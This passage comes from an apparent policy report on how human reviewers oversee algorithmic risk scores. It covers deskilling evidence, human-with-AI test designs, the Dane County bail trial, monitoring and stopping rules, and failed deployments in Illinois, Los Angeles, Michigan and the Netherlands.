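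None of these experiments retested trained and untrained reviewers months later, so they don't show whether any improvement lasts. An agency could find out by training half of its reviewers and testing everyone with planted errors before the course, soon after it and six months later. The other half could take the course after the last test.

### Loss of skill

The best-known evidence that relying on an automated aid may erode skill is a colonoscopy study by Budzyń and colleagues. After doctors began using AI, the share of their unaided procedures in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. According to Sánchez, 19 experienced doctors at four centers in Poland performed 1,443 procedures without AI during the three months before and the three months after it came into routine use. The drop was 6 percentage points, with a margin of error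 from 1.6 to 10.5.

Seasonal variation, changes in patients, or changes in doctors' effort could explain some of the drop. Three months is also too short to show a lasting loss.

A newer Norwegian trial found no clear loss after doctors stopped using the AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 procedures before they used the AI, while they used it and after its removal. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more, so their rates aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones.

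| Study and doctors | Without AI, before | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced doctors | 28.4% | Not compared | 22.4%, while AI was in routine use |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2%, after removal |
| Pedersen and colleagues, 7 inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3%, after removal |

The AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. Their rate stayed somewhat higher afterwards, but the difference disappeared once the researchers adjusted for patients and other factors, so they found no lasting gain or loss.

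Pedersen and colleagues suggest that both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other procedures, so any effect on their habits may have been stronger, and it might fade once doctors stop using the AI. But the Norwegian results don't rule out a substantial loss. By a rough calculation, the margin of error for the experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 percent. The inexperienced doctors also gained up to two years of practice during the trial, which could have hidden a loss.

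Doctors who look for growths on a screen may not lose skill at the same rate as caseworkers who read family histories. But Gan and Gan cite research showing that skills that depend on thinking and accuracy decay faster without use than physical skills do. One course at hiring is therefore unlikely to keep reviewers competent for years if they mostly rely on the score.

### Time, information and authority

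A well-trained reviewer can still fail if the job allows too little time or makes corrections laborious. The pathology experts in *Stuck on Suggestions* wrongly switched to the AI's answer in about 7 percent of assessments with or without time pressure, but time pressure seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomized experiment in which 2,784 participants corrected fewer wrong AI suggestions when a correction took extra work. An agency that lets reviewers accept a score with one click but requires a page of reasons for an override encourages them to accept it.

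Ugale (2026) makes a similar point about fraud examiners in *Bias in the Loop*. He argues that over-reliance on risk scores is a predictable result of how people decide under pressure. In his view, agencies should treat it as a design problem and run pilots to learn how examiners actually use the scores.

Training reviewers to check inputs is also pointless if the agency shows them only the score. An Allegheny screener could catch a false zero because another system showed the correct records. Extra explanation helps only in some circumstances. *Trusting the Tool* summarizes research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the AI's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone.

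An individual reviewer can't detect some errors, however much information the screen shows. Sánchez describes a sepsis warning system that hundreds of US hospitals had adopted before anyone independently evaluated it. When researchers checked 38,455 hospital stays, they found that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that only 12 percent of its alerts were correct. Clinicians saw one patient at a time, so they couldn't calculate either figure from their own experience.

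Reviewers also need the authority to act on what they notice. If a hotline screener needs a supervisor's approval to dismiss a false flag, recognizing the flag as false helps only when the supervisor is available and willing to listen. If managers question every override but never an accepted score, staff will learn to accept scores regardless of their training.

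## How can the reviewer and the score be tested together, before and after launch?

An agency can validate its score, train its reviewers and give them time and authority, and still not know whether the reviewers decide better with the score than without it. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment that shows why. People did several classification tasks with help from an AI's predictions. On the two tasks below, the AI was equally accurate, the interface was the same, and the participants came from the same pool.

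| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On the hotel reviews, people did better with the AI than without it, but they would have done even better by accepting every prediction. On the birds, people and the AI together did better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are more accurate than the AI are also better at judging when to trust it. The AI was 73 percent accurate in both cases, so an evaluator could not have determined from that figure whether adding a person would help.

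### Person alone, score alone, and both together

A joint test therefore needs three sets of decisions on comparable cases: those people make without the score, those that would result from always following the score, and those people make with the score. If people do better with the score than without it, the score is worth giving to staff. If they also do better than the score alone, the reviewer is improving on the score, as laws on human review assume. Vaccaro and colleagues note that many studies only compare people's decisions with and without the score.

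An agency should report results separately for right and wrong recommendations, because a reviewer's corrections and mistakes can cancel out in the overall accuracy. Suppose a score gives the right recommendation in 900 of 1,000 cases. A reviewer corrects 20 of the 100 wrong recommendations but rejects 20 of the right ones. The total is still 900, the same as without review, yet 40 people got a different decision. If the same reviewer would have decided 50 of the 100 cases with wrong recommendations correctly without the score, the score also made the reviewer worse at the cases review is meant to catch.

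### Tests before launch

The cheapest joint test uses closed cases. Staff decide them again from the file as it stood on the day of the original decision, and a computer shows them the score for a randomly chosen half of the cases. The agency then works out what recommendation would have followed from the score alone in each case. To reliably detect a rise in correct decisions from 70 to 75 percent, the agency would need roughly 1,250 decisions with the score and 1,250 without it. At the Douglas County team's pace of 12 minutes per referral, that is about 500 hours of work.

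This test can show that staff misread the score or follow it too readily. But a closed file contains only what someone wrote down, and a screener can't ask the caller another question. During the test, staff have no queue of waiting calls, and no child is at risk. The agency also doesn't know the right answer for most calls that the original screener dismissed.

A silent trial costs more because engineers have to connect the software to live data. The system scores each new case, but staff don't see the scores, so the agency can compare the person alone with the score alone on real cases. It can also compare each score with one that an analyst calculates by hand from the original records. Fogliato and colleagues found that only 22 percent of Allegheny County's displayed scores were exactly right, so an analyst who checked five at random would have had only about a one in 2,000 chance of finding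 all five correct and missing the fault.

A limited pilot can show how staff react to a score, which a silent trial can't because staff never see the score. One office uses the score for real decisions, and the agency records how long cases take, which recommendations staff reject and whether they open the underlying records. If the pilot office improves, though, the cause could be the score, an enthusiastic manager or an easier month. A small pilot can also miss rare harm. If staff dismiss 300 calls and none of the children is later seriously hurt, the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as one in 100.

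A randomized trial solves the comparison problem by using chance to decide which live cases come with a score. It needs many cases and a long wait for outcomes. Researchers must also decide what to randomize. If the same judge sees scores in some hearings and not in others, the judge may learn from the scores and decide the other hearings differently, which would make the score's effect look smaller than it is. If the court instead gives scores to only some judges, the result depends partly on which judges it picked. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) uses real bail cases and simulated judges to study how such choices change the effect that a trial measures. The cases come from a randomized trial of a bail score in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which researchers tracked what defendants did afterward.

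### The Dane County trial

Soon after an arrest in Dane County, a court commissioner decides whether the defendant can leave jail on a signature bond, which costs nothing, or must deposit cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) rates the risk of missing court and the risk of a new arrest, each from 1 to 6, and adds a flag for violence. A second formula combines the ratings and the flag with local policy to recommend a type of release. The commissioner can reject the recommendation.

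The county assigned the PSA by case number. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), a court employee numbered cases in the order they arrived, and nobody else knew the pending numbers, so prosecutors couldn't choose a case's group. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, the commissioner, the prosecutor and the defense lawyer all had the PSA in half of the hearings, so the trial measured the effect of giving the score to all three.

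*Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) reports the final results after two years of follow-up. Commissioners moved modestly toward the recommendations. Among defendants who scored 5 for risk of a new arrest, 45 percent got a signature bond when the PSA was available and 58 percent when it wasn't. Most of that difference came from defendants who had to deposit $500 or less instead.

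The changed decisions had no measurable effect on later outcomes. In hearings with the PSA, 28 percent of defendants were involved in new criminal activity before their case ended, compared with 27 percent in hearings without it, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found no significant change in missed court dates, violent crime, days in jail or measures of racial fairness.

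Danser and colleagues offer two tentative explanations. The first is that the PSA didn't separate risks well in Dane County, since defendants with high and low scores for missing court missed it at surprisingly similar rates. That comparison covers only people who spent at least a day out of jail, and supervision may have lowered the rate among high scorers. The second is that bail hardly affects behavior; they estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on low cash bail. Even if bail hardly affects behavior, a better score might have helped commissioners spare people unnecessary bail, and the time defendants spent in jail didn't fall either.

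The trial can't show how often commissioners noticed a wrong score, because the researchers varied only whether a score was available, not whether it was right.

### Estimating what the score would have done alone

The trial had no group in which the PSA decided alone. In *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues worked out how to make all three comparisons without such a group, and applied the method to 1,891 first arrests from the trial's interim data.

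They count two kinds of error: a signature bond for someone who is then arrested again, and cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Nobody can observe the second kind directly. But a little algebra gives the total number of errors in each half of the trial:

errors = cash-bail decisions + 2 × (signature bonds followed by a new arrest) − defendants who would be arrested again if all had signature bonds

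The last number is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because chance decided which hearings had the PSA. It therefore cancels out when one total is subtracted from the other. In an invented example with 1,000 hearings in each half, judges without the score require cash bail 300 times, and police later arrest 140 of the people on signature bonds. With the score, judges require cash bail 280 times, and police later arrest 130 of the people on signature bonds. The total without the score is 300 + (2 × 140), or 580, minus the unknown number. The total with the score is 280 + (2 × 130), or 540, minus the same number. The score has prevented 40 errors, although the researchers can't say how many errors there were in either half.

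This works only if the score affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. A defense lawyer could have told a client about the PSA, but that seems unlikely to have changed many people's behavior.

When testing the score alone, the researchers lack outcomes for cases in which the PSA recommended a signature bond but the judge required cash bail. This happened in 89 of the 943 hearings without the PSA. The researchers calculate the result under the best and worst assumptions about these missing outcomes, and use data from hearings with and without the PSA to narrow the range.

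The PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate. The judge still decided against about 48 percent of recommendations for cash bail when the PSA was visible, compared with 57 percent when it wasn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues found no sign that seeing the PSA made the judge better at choosing which recommendations to reject.

The PSA alone would have done worse than the judge, mainly because it would have required cash bail for more people who didn't need it. In the 2024 version of the paper, Ben-Michael and colleagues found the same excess of unnecessary bail when they counted missed court dates or violent crime instead of any new crime. The judge is clearly preferable if one considers an unnecessary cash bail at least 1.78 times as bad as a signature bond followed by a new arrest. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and the PSA was not clearly better at any ratio the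 researchers tried.

Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than an algorithm with the same release rate. In Dane County, the two rates differed. In hearings where the judge did not see the score, the PSA recommended cash bail about 36 percent of the time, and the judge required it 25 percent of the time. Some of the PSA's extra errors may therefore come from a strict cut-off rather than poor ranking. The county could have tested a more lenient cut-off on the same data before drawing conclusions about the score itself.

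The researchers also tried to identify when the judge should see the PSA. Under the best simple rule they found, the judge would see it only for defendants with the violence flag and fairly high scores on both other scales. That rule would lower the error rate by only about one percentage point compared with never showing the PSA.

### What a larger body of experiments found

One trial with one bail tool can't show what usually happens. Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 review combined 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023, most of which used older kinds of AI rather than text generators. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) did the same for generative AI, with 1,955 results from 420 papers. The table gives the average differences, measured in standard deviations.

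| Review | People with AI, compared with people alone | People with AI, compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2024, mostly older AI | 0.64 better | 0.23 worse |
| 2026, generative AI | 0.53 better | 0.35 worse |

In both reviews, AI helped people, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The 2024 review is more relevant to risk scores, because the 2026 review excludes simple predictive models. That review also used AI agents to find the studies and extract the data, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage.

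The older review found losses when people chose between fixed options, as most reviewers of risk scores do. The result depended most on whether people or the AI were better at the task. The combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations when people were better, but did worse than the AI by 0.54 when the AI was better. Showing people an explanation or the AI's confidence made no significant difference. The experiments varied enormously, so the average of −0.23 poorly predicts the effect in any particular office.

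The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) re-examined the 74 papers in the 2024 review. The typical study had one session, about 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback on whether the person or the AI was right. Only ten studies gave such feedback in any condition. In those conditions, people and AI together tended to do slightly better than either alone, but the estimate was too uncertain to rule out no benefit.

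The difference was larger when the AI explained its predictions. With explanations but no feedback, the human and AI together did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone. With explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, although that estimate is also uncertain. No study randomly assigned participants to receive feedback or not, so Berger and colleagues can't conclude that feedback caused the improvement.

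An agency that tests staff on closed cases should therefore decide what feedback they will get at work and give them the same feedback in the test. A hotline screener may hear how an investigation ended but seldom learns what happened to a family after a dismissed call. A test that reveals every outcome could overstate how well the screener will perform with the score at work.

### Plans that assume the reviewer succeeds

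An agency that hasn't tested the reviewer and the score together has to base its plans partly on guesses about the reviewer. Chohlas-Wood (2026) states such guesses openly in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*. From October 2027, US states will have to pay part of the cost of food benefits if their payment error rates reach 6 percent. The study simulates how states could reduce errors by having experienced staff check cases before paying benefits.

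In one version, a risk score selects cases, and the reviewer searches them for mistakes. The reviewer spends ten minutes on each part of a case and has a 50 percent chance of finding and fixing the errors there. In another, AI reads the file and points to a specific discrepancy. The reviewer then needs five minutes and fixes a real error 80 percent of the time. Under these assumptions, combining risk scores with AI flags would bring 26 of 27 jurisdictions below the threshold, and using risk scores alone would typically cost about seven times as much.

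Nobody measured the 50 and 80 percent, so Chohlas-Wood varied them.

| Assumption about the reviewer | Jurisdictions below 6 percent with the combined method | Typical cost of risk scores alone, compared with the combined method |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 26 | About 7 times |
| Fixes 60% of flagged errors | 24 | Not given |
| Fixes 100% of flagged errors | 27 | Not given |
| Fixes errors in 80% of searches, not 50% | 27 | 2.8 times |
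| Fixes errors in 90% of searches | 27 | 2.5 times |

The combined method usually remains cheaper, but its advantage shrinks by more than half if reviewers are as good at searching a file as at checking a flag. The simulation counts the time reviewers spend on false flags, but not the possibility that a reviewer who trusts the AI too much could change a correct payment because of one.

Chohlas-Wood recommends first comparing the AI's flags with human assessments, then running pilots to measure how accurately and quickly reviewers handle flags in their normal work. A state could put the pilots' figures into the same simulation before it funds either method.

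### Monitoring after launch

A good test result before launch can go out of date as the data, the caseload and the staff change. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the person who checks individual outputs from the people who look for problems across many cases. A reviewer who sees one file at a time can't do the second job, so an agency has to assign it to someone else.

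Input checks should come first because they can find a fault within days. Each week, an analyst can recalculate a random sample of scores from the original records. Software can also count blank fields, zeros and failed database queries, and compare the counts with those from the silent trial.

To detect drift in the score, the agency can track the share of cases the score flags. If a hotline receives 2,000 calls a month and the score normally flags 15 percent of them, the share will fall outside 13 to 17 percent by chance in only about one month in 80. A bigger change could mean that families have changed, a data feed has broken or the county has started taking different calls. This check would miss a fault present from the first day, as in Allegheny County, because the flawed figures would become the baseline. The agency also has to compare predicted rates with actual outcomes, but for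 a two-year prediction those outcomes will arrive too late to serve as an early warning.

Override rates are useful for spotting changes, even though they can't measure skill. If one supervisor's rate falls from 40 to 5 percent while colleagues with similar cases stay at 40, someone should find out why. The agency should also compare rates between groups, such as Black and white families. It should use recalculated scores for this comparison, because faulty scores can create a misleading gap, as they did in Allegheny County.

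Time per case has a similar use. Reviewers who approve a recommendation in 20 seconds can't have read a family's history, and the software's log records whether they opened it. But a long review isn't necessarily a good one, and staff would learn to meet a minimum time by leaving the screen open.

None of these records shows whether reviewers still catch errors, so the agency has to keep testing reviewers with seeded cases. It can also continue the randomized trial on a small scale by hiding the score in, say, one case in 20. Those cases show how well staff now decide without the score and give them regular practice at doing so. Hiding the score could harm someone if the score improves decisions, so the agency should hide it in a smaller share of cases as evidence builds that it helps.

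### A stopping rule fixed in advance

Once a system is running, managers have reasons to explain away a bad result. They have spent the money and retrained the staff, and a vendor may promise that the next version will be better. A rule written before launch makes this harder. It should name the measure, the limit, the number of cases needed, the person who must act and how staff will decide cases in the meantime. A child-abuse hotline might adopt limits like these, which are invented:

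| Result | Response |
|---|---|
| More than two of 50 recalculated scores differ from the screen | Hide all scores that day until engineers find the cause |
| The share of flagged calls leaves the 13 to 17 percent range | Check the data within a week; revalidate the score if the data are sound |
| Reviewers together catch fewer than 60 percent of 200 planted errors | Stop showing recommendations until changes to training or the screen bring the rate back up |
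| After a year, decisions are no better with the score than when it is hidden | Stop using the score |

The two problems need different responses. A data fault can harm families every day, and staff can return to their old procedure at once. A score that fails to improve decisions does less harm each day, but the agency needs many cases to establish that failure. It should therefore work out beforehand the smallest improvement its trial could detect. Otherwise, it might stop using a useful score only because the trial was too small.

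Frequent checks also create false alarms. If a monthly test has a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is about 46 percent. Lowering the monthly chance to 0.4 percent reduces the yearly chance to about 5 percent, but the agency will be slower to notice small problems. The agency can reasonably accept more false alarms when checking for data faults, because hiding the score for a day does little harm.

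The rule also has to cover a result that shows neither benefit nor harm. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019), a December memo, announced that Dane County would provide the PSA for all eligible defendants in custody from January 3, 2020, four years before the final results arrived. The Dane County Community Justice Council's *2024 Year in Review* reported that the tool had failed to bring the hoped-for improvements and that the research was contributing to "ongoing discussions", but announced no decision to keep or drop the PSA. A rule written in 2017 could have limited the score to half of the hearings until the results were in, and stated how large an improvement would justify extending it to the rest.

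## What have evaluations of failed deployments found?

Dane County ran a trial that showed no measurable benefit from its score. Other agencies learned of their failures from deaths, lawsuits, reporters or inspectors. Investigators then usually looked closely at the score or the software's rules, but seldom counted how many wrong results the reviewers caught. Michigan's unemployment agency came closest to such a count by rechecking tens of thousands of fraud findings.

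### Illinois: a score shown as a probability

George Sheldon took charge of the Illinois Department of Children and Family Services in 2015, after a series of child deaths. According to the Chicago Tribune's *Data mining program designed to predict child abuse proves unreliable, DCFS says*, his reforms centered on a $366,000 program called Rapid Safety Feedback. The nonprofit Eckerd Connects and its commercial partner, Mindshare Technology, searched the department's files and gave each child named in an abuse allegation a score from 1 to 100.

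Staff saw that score described as a probability. Route Fifty's *Illinois drops predictive analytics for at-risk children* (2017) reports that the program rated 4,100 children as having at least a 90 percent chance of death or serious injury within two years, and Gizmodo adds that 369 children were rated at 100 percent. These can't have been real probabilities, because they imply that about 3,700 of the 4,100 children would be killed or badly hurt.

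Eckerd later said it regretted the wording. WCBU's *DCFS Ends Predictive Program* (2017) reports Eckerd's explanation that the score showed only how closely a child's case matched earlier ones. The score doesn't seem to have been a simple rank either. If 90 had meant "higher than 90 percent of cases", about a tenth of the children would have scored that high, but according to Eckerd Connects' *Response to Chicago Tribune story*, the 4,100 who did were less than 3 percent of more than 150,000 cases.

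Eckerd also says it recommends that experienced staff trained on the model, rather than front-line caseworkers, use the scores. In Illinois, the alerts overwhelmed caseworkers. Someone who sees "90 percent" next to thousands of names can't treat every case as an emergency and has no way to tell which cases are emergencies.

The evidence offered for the program before its failure came from Florida. An Eckerd official told Congress in 2016 that Hillsborough County had seen no maltreatment deaths among the children Eckerd served in the three years after the program began there, according to GCN (2016). This is weak evidence that the score worked, because a county that averages one such death every 18 months would go three years without any about one time in seven by chance. Eckerd also credited the program with better supervision and more follow-up by case managers, which could have protected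 children even if the score was worthless.

Beverly Walker, Sheldon's successor, ended the program in December 2017 because it "didn't seem to be predicting much". It had failed to flag some children who died, including two under the age of two who had been the subject of several allegations. Missed deaths are a good reason to investigate a score, but even a useful score will miss many rare events. A proper test would compare how often children above and below a given score later came to harm.

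The department may also have had a data problem. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the department wanted to change how it indexes and links investigations, and was considering a change in the law so that it could keep records of unproven allegations. If the files did not connect a child to earlier reports, the formula could not take those reports into account.

### Los Angeles: false positives and ignored warnings

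Los Angeles County dropped Project AURA without using it on a live case, according to WitnessLA. The software company SAS applied it to old abuse reports and gave each child a score from 0 to 1,000. A score of 800 or more meant the highest risk, according to LAist.

Michael Nash, a retired judge who ran the county's Office of Child Protection, reported in *Examination of Using Structured Decision Making and Predictive Analytics* (2017) that AURA had correctly identified 171 children at the highest risk and produced 3,829 false positives. About 4 percent of its flags were therefore correct.

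SAS had promoted a much larger number. According to LAist, the company claimed that AURA identified the most serious cases accurately 76 percent of the time. The Imprint's *Uncharted Waters* explains that 76 percent was AURA's hit rate, the share of serious cases that it flagged. A reader could easily take the claim to mean that three-quarters of the flagged children were later harmed.

Neither number shows that AURA ranked children badly. A hit rate of 76 percent and 171 correct flags imply about 225 serious cases in all. If SAS had scored 100,000 children, for example, a flagged child would have been 19 times as likely as the average child to be seriously hurt. Most flags were wrong mainly because such injuries are rare.

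Nash objected that so many false positives could overwhelm the department. Whether they would depends on what the department does with each flag. If a supervisor spent 12 minutes rereading each file, 4,000 flags would take 800 hours. Visiting every home urgently would take far longer, and removing the children would harm thousands of families. Nash also objected that SAS kept its formula secret, so nobody could see why a score was high.

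His report covers reviewers in more detail when it discusses Structured Decision Making (SDM), the tool the county already used. SDM is a set of questionnaires that caseworkers complete themselves, including one on the risk that someone will report the family again. A 2014 state study found that families in higher risk categories had worse outcomes across California. Courts or caseworkers removed a child from 1.5 percent of low-risk families and 13.4 percent of very-high-risk families within 18 months. Nobody had validated the tool for Los Angeles alone.

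The county asked for the report after an 11-year-old boy, Yonatan A., died in August 2016. Caseworkers had investigated his family four times during his life, and each time SDM had rated the family at high risk of another report. Nash concluded that the tool appeared to have been right, and asked what the department had done in response to the ratings.

An analysis of 1,225 referrals that ended in a death, a near-death or another critical incident suggests that staff often disregarded high ratings. The state's SDM manual recommended opening a case for every high-risk or very-high-risk family unless staff recorded a reason not to. The table covers children with those ratings.

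| Allegation | Case opened | No case opened | Share opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substantiated | 304 | 167 | 65% |
| Not substantiated | 5 | 162 | 3% |

A 2010 county memo helps explain the second row. It told staff never to open a case for a child without a substantiated allegation, whatever the risk rating. Yet in these referrals more children died after an unsubstantiated allegation (167) than after a substantiated one (99). Because the analysis includes only bad outcomes, it can't show how many high-risk families did well without a case.

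Some caseworkers told Nash's office that they mostly used SDM to document decisions they had already made. A high rating is unlikely to change the mind of a caseworker who fills in the form after deciding.

Nash recommended keeping SDM, retraining everyone who used it and changing the policy on high-risk families. The county has since adopted a newer tool, which Los Angeles County DCFS (2024) credits with improving safety. The newer tool sorts new investigations by the probability of future involvement with the child-protection system. That outcome is much more common than death or serious injury, so a smaller share of the tool's flags should be wrong.

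### Michigan: errors with and without staff

Michigan's unemployment agency used software called MiDAS to find benefit fraud. MiDAS mainly looked for mismatches between records, so it was closer to matching rules than to a risk score. Northern Express describes a claimant with a part-time job who was paid every two weeks and reported half of each payment as her weekly income. Her employer had reported what she earned each week, the figures didn't match, and MiDAS classified the mismatch as fraud. She needed a year and a half to clear her name.

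Michigan had cut spending heavily after the 2008 recession, and its unemployment agency owed the federal government money, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024). Government Technology reports that the agency's MiDAS system made fraud findings with no human check from October 1, 2013, to August 7, 2015. State law set penalties as high as 400 percent.

The agency later reviewed its findings in stages. It also rechecked cases that the software had flagged but staff had helped handle.

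| Stage of the review | Software alone | Some staff involvement |
|---|---|---|
| Early results | 93% reversed, of about 22,000 | 47.5% reversed, of 14,454 |
| Final results, August 2017 | 85% reversed, of 40,195 | About 44% reversed, of 22,589 |

The early results come from Michigan Public (2017) and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). The final figure for software alone comes from MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). The last cell is calculated from the MIRS article and the total of about 44,000 reversals in WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017).

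Staff involvement seems to have cut the error rate by about half, but the cases with and without it weren't alike. Where staff were involved, they had also been in contact with the claimant, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). People who respond to an accusation can correct the facts, and they may differ from people who never see the letter accusing them. The lower error rate could be due more to claimants' answers than to the skill of the staff.

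A reversal also doesn't prove that the claimant was honest. In the batch of 14,454 cases, 72 percent of the reversals involved averaging a person's wages over a whole quarter. Suppose someone earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a 13-week quarter, loses the job and claims benefits for the other eight weeks. Averaging assigns $500 to every week, so the person appears to have worked while claiming benefits. After the US Department of Labor disallowed the practice, the agency reversed these findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures. Those were often hard to get, so some of the people it cleared may have hidden their earnings.

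Averaging may also explain why staff did not correct so many wrong findings. An employee who followed the agency's practice would have reached the same wrong conclusion as the software, however carefully they read the file. Other mistakes were easier to find. In 5 percent of the reversals, or about 340 cases, the claimant had not been overpaid at all, so fraud was impossible.

A small audit would have shown that the automated findings were unreliable. If 85 percent were wrong, the chance that five picked at random would all be correct was about 1 in 13,000.

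The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings in August 2015, and in 2017 it agreed to refund $20.8 million. A new state law required a person to verify fraud findings, according to the Associated Press (2017). That requirement would not have been enough by itself, because staff had already been involved in the group of cases where more than four in ten findings failed on review. Reviewers also needed weekly wage records and a lawful rule for reading them. The agency later awarded Deloitte a $78 million contract to replace MiDAS, according to Bridge Michigan.

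### The Dutch childcare benefit: selected without a reason

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to estimate which applications for childcare benefit were likely to contain errors or fraud. Employees manually checked the applications with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these employees received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

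If the model gives no reason for selecting a family, an employee can't check whether the selection was justified. They can only search the file for something wrong, and a careful search of any long application may turn up a missing signature or a late form. Finding one makes the selection look correct even if it was based on a bad reason. The Dutch data-protection authority found that the model had unlawfully factored in whether applicants had Dutch nationality. In 2021 it fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and other misuse of nationality data.

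The model was only one cause of the wider scandal. The tax authority also applied the law so strictly that when a reviewer correctly spotted a minor error, parents could have to repay a full year's benefit, which could ruin the family financially.

The authority later advised that an official who reviews a selection must understand the process well enough to judge whether the selection was right, as quoted in the Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik*.

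### OxRec in Dutch probation

The same report, which the Dutch justice inspectorate published in February 2026, is the most detailed of these investigations. It covers OxRec, a score for the risk of reoffending within one or two years. Dutch probation officers, who advise prosecutors and judges about suspects and convicted people, have used OxRec since 2018. They used it about 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024.

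The same officer rates the person and reviews the score. The officer gathers information on matters such as housing, work and drug use, enters the answers, sees the score, and then gives a final judgment of the person's risk. The score goes automatically into the report to the court.

Researchers at Oxford built OxRec from the records of 37,100 Swedish prisoners. In a validation study before launch, they tested it on 15,401 Dutch people. Its AUC was 0.68, compared with 0.75 in Sweden. It also greatly overestimated the risk of reoffending, so the researchers scaled all predictions down by the same factor.

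But the weights still came from Swedish prisoners, and the Dutch version defined 11 of the 13 items differently. In Sweden a person counted as employed only with paid work, while Dutch officers also count volunteering and caring for children as employment.

The probation service's software then applied the formula wrongly. The inspectorate read the program code and found three faults:

- The formulas for prisoners and non-prisoners were the wrong way round, which raised the scores of people who had not been in prison and lowered those of people who had.
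- People held for less than six months counted as non-prisoners. For them, this mistake happened to cancel out the first.
- Drug problems had a weight of 0.512 instead of 0.571 in the formula for general reoffending.

The service had also left out two of the original items without recalculating the other weights. One was severe mental illness, so the software treated everyone as not having one. An officer advising on a person with psychosis therefore saw a score that was too low and had nowhere to enter the diagnosis.

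To estimate the effect, the inspectorate ran about 2.9 million combinations of answers through the faulty version and the intended one.

| Outcome predicted | Same category | Category too low | Category too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reoffending | 78.8% | 14.4% | 6.7% |
| Violent reoffending | 94.2% | 4.2% | 1.7% |

These are shares of possible combinations, not of people. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid said in its press release, *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), that risk was wrong in about a quarter of the recommendations, but the simulation can't show that. It is also uncertain whether the errors in real cases mostly made scores too low or too high. Three of the four possible answers about time in custody describe people held for at least six months, the group whose scores the swapped formula lowered. In a real caseload with many suspects who have never been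 in prison, more of the scores could have been too high.

Dutch officers used the faulty tool for seven years. Allegheny screeners could compensate for a similar software fault by opening the correct records. That would not have helped the Dutch officers, who already had the right facts, because the mistake was in the arithmetic and the screen didn't show how much each answer contributed. But Oxford's formula was public and the predicted chance was never exactly right, so anyone who had worked through a few cases by hand would almost certainly have found the problem.

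Officers' final judgments matched OxRec's category in 78 percent of cases. Nobody recorded what the officers would have decided without the score, so this agreement doesn't prove automation bias. The training gives more cause for concern, because a podcast told staff that an officer's own judgment was as reliable as tossing a coin. Other training material told officers that they could depart from the score if they gave reasons. The five officers whom the inspectorate interviewed gave OxRec as much weight as their own assessment, and said that the score sometimes determined their decision in doubtful cases.

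Officers could also misread the separate tools they used for men suspected or convicted of sexual offenses. "High" starts at a 19.6 percent chance of reoffending on one of these tools, STATIC-99R, but on OxRec it starts at 50 percent for any offense and 30 percent for violence. The software showed the percentage for OxRec but not for STATIC-99R, so an officer could easily assume that the two labels meant the same thing.

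The probation service had also been warned about discrimination in 2020, when the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued that OxRec's neighborhood score could stand in for ethnicity. The service decided that there was no discrimination without testing for it, and said that the neighborhood score changed the results by only 0 to 2 percent on average. The government has since told Parliament that the service is examining OxRec for discriminatory elements (Tweede Kamer, 2026).

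The inspectorate recommended suspending OxRec if the service couldn't correct it quickly. The Dutch Ministry of Justice and Security reported that the service had paused the tool and planned to resume using it after making the improvements. The inspectorate did not examine how the wrong scores affected advice or sentences.

### Employers, health insurers and hospitals

Much of the evidence comes from regulators and courts, because private organizations rarely have to publish what went wrong. In 2026 the ICO reported on more than 30 employers that used automated recruitment tools. Many of these tools give applicants a "fit" score based on written answers or skills tests. Most of the employers believed their hiring managers made the decisions, but the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* found that managers often looked closely only at applicants with high scores.

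In the ICO's case study, a manager sees applicants marked red, amber or green, along with all their answers. The manager was trained to review every applicant, but reads the green applications and some of the amber ones, and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO treats those rejections as automated decisions, even though a person issued them.

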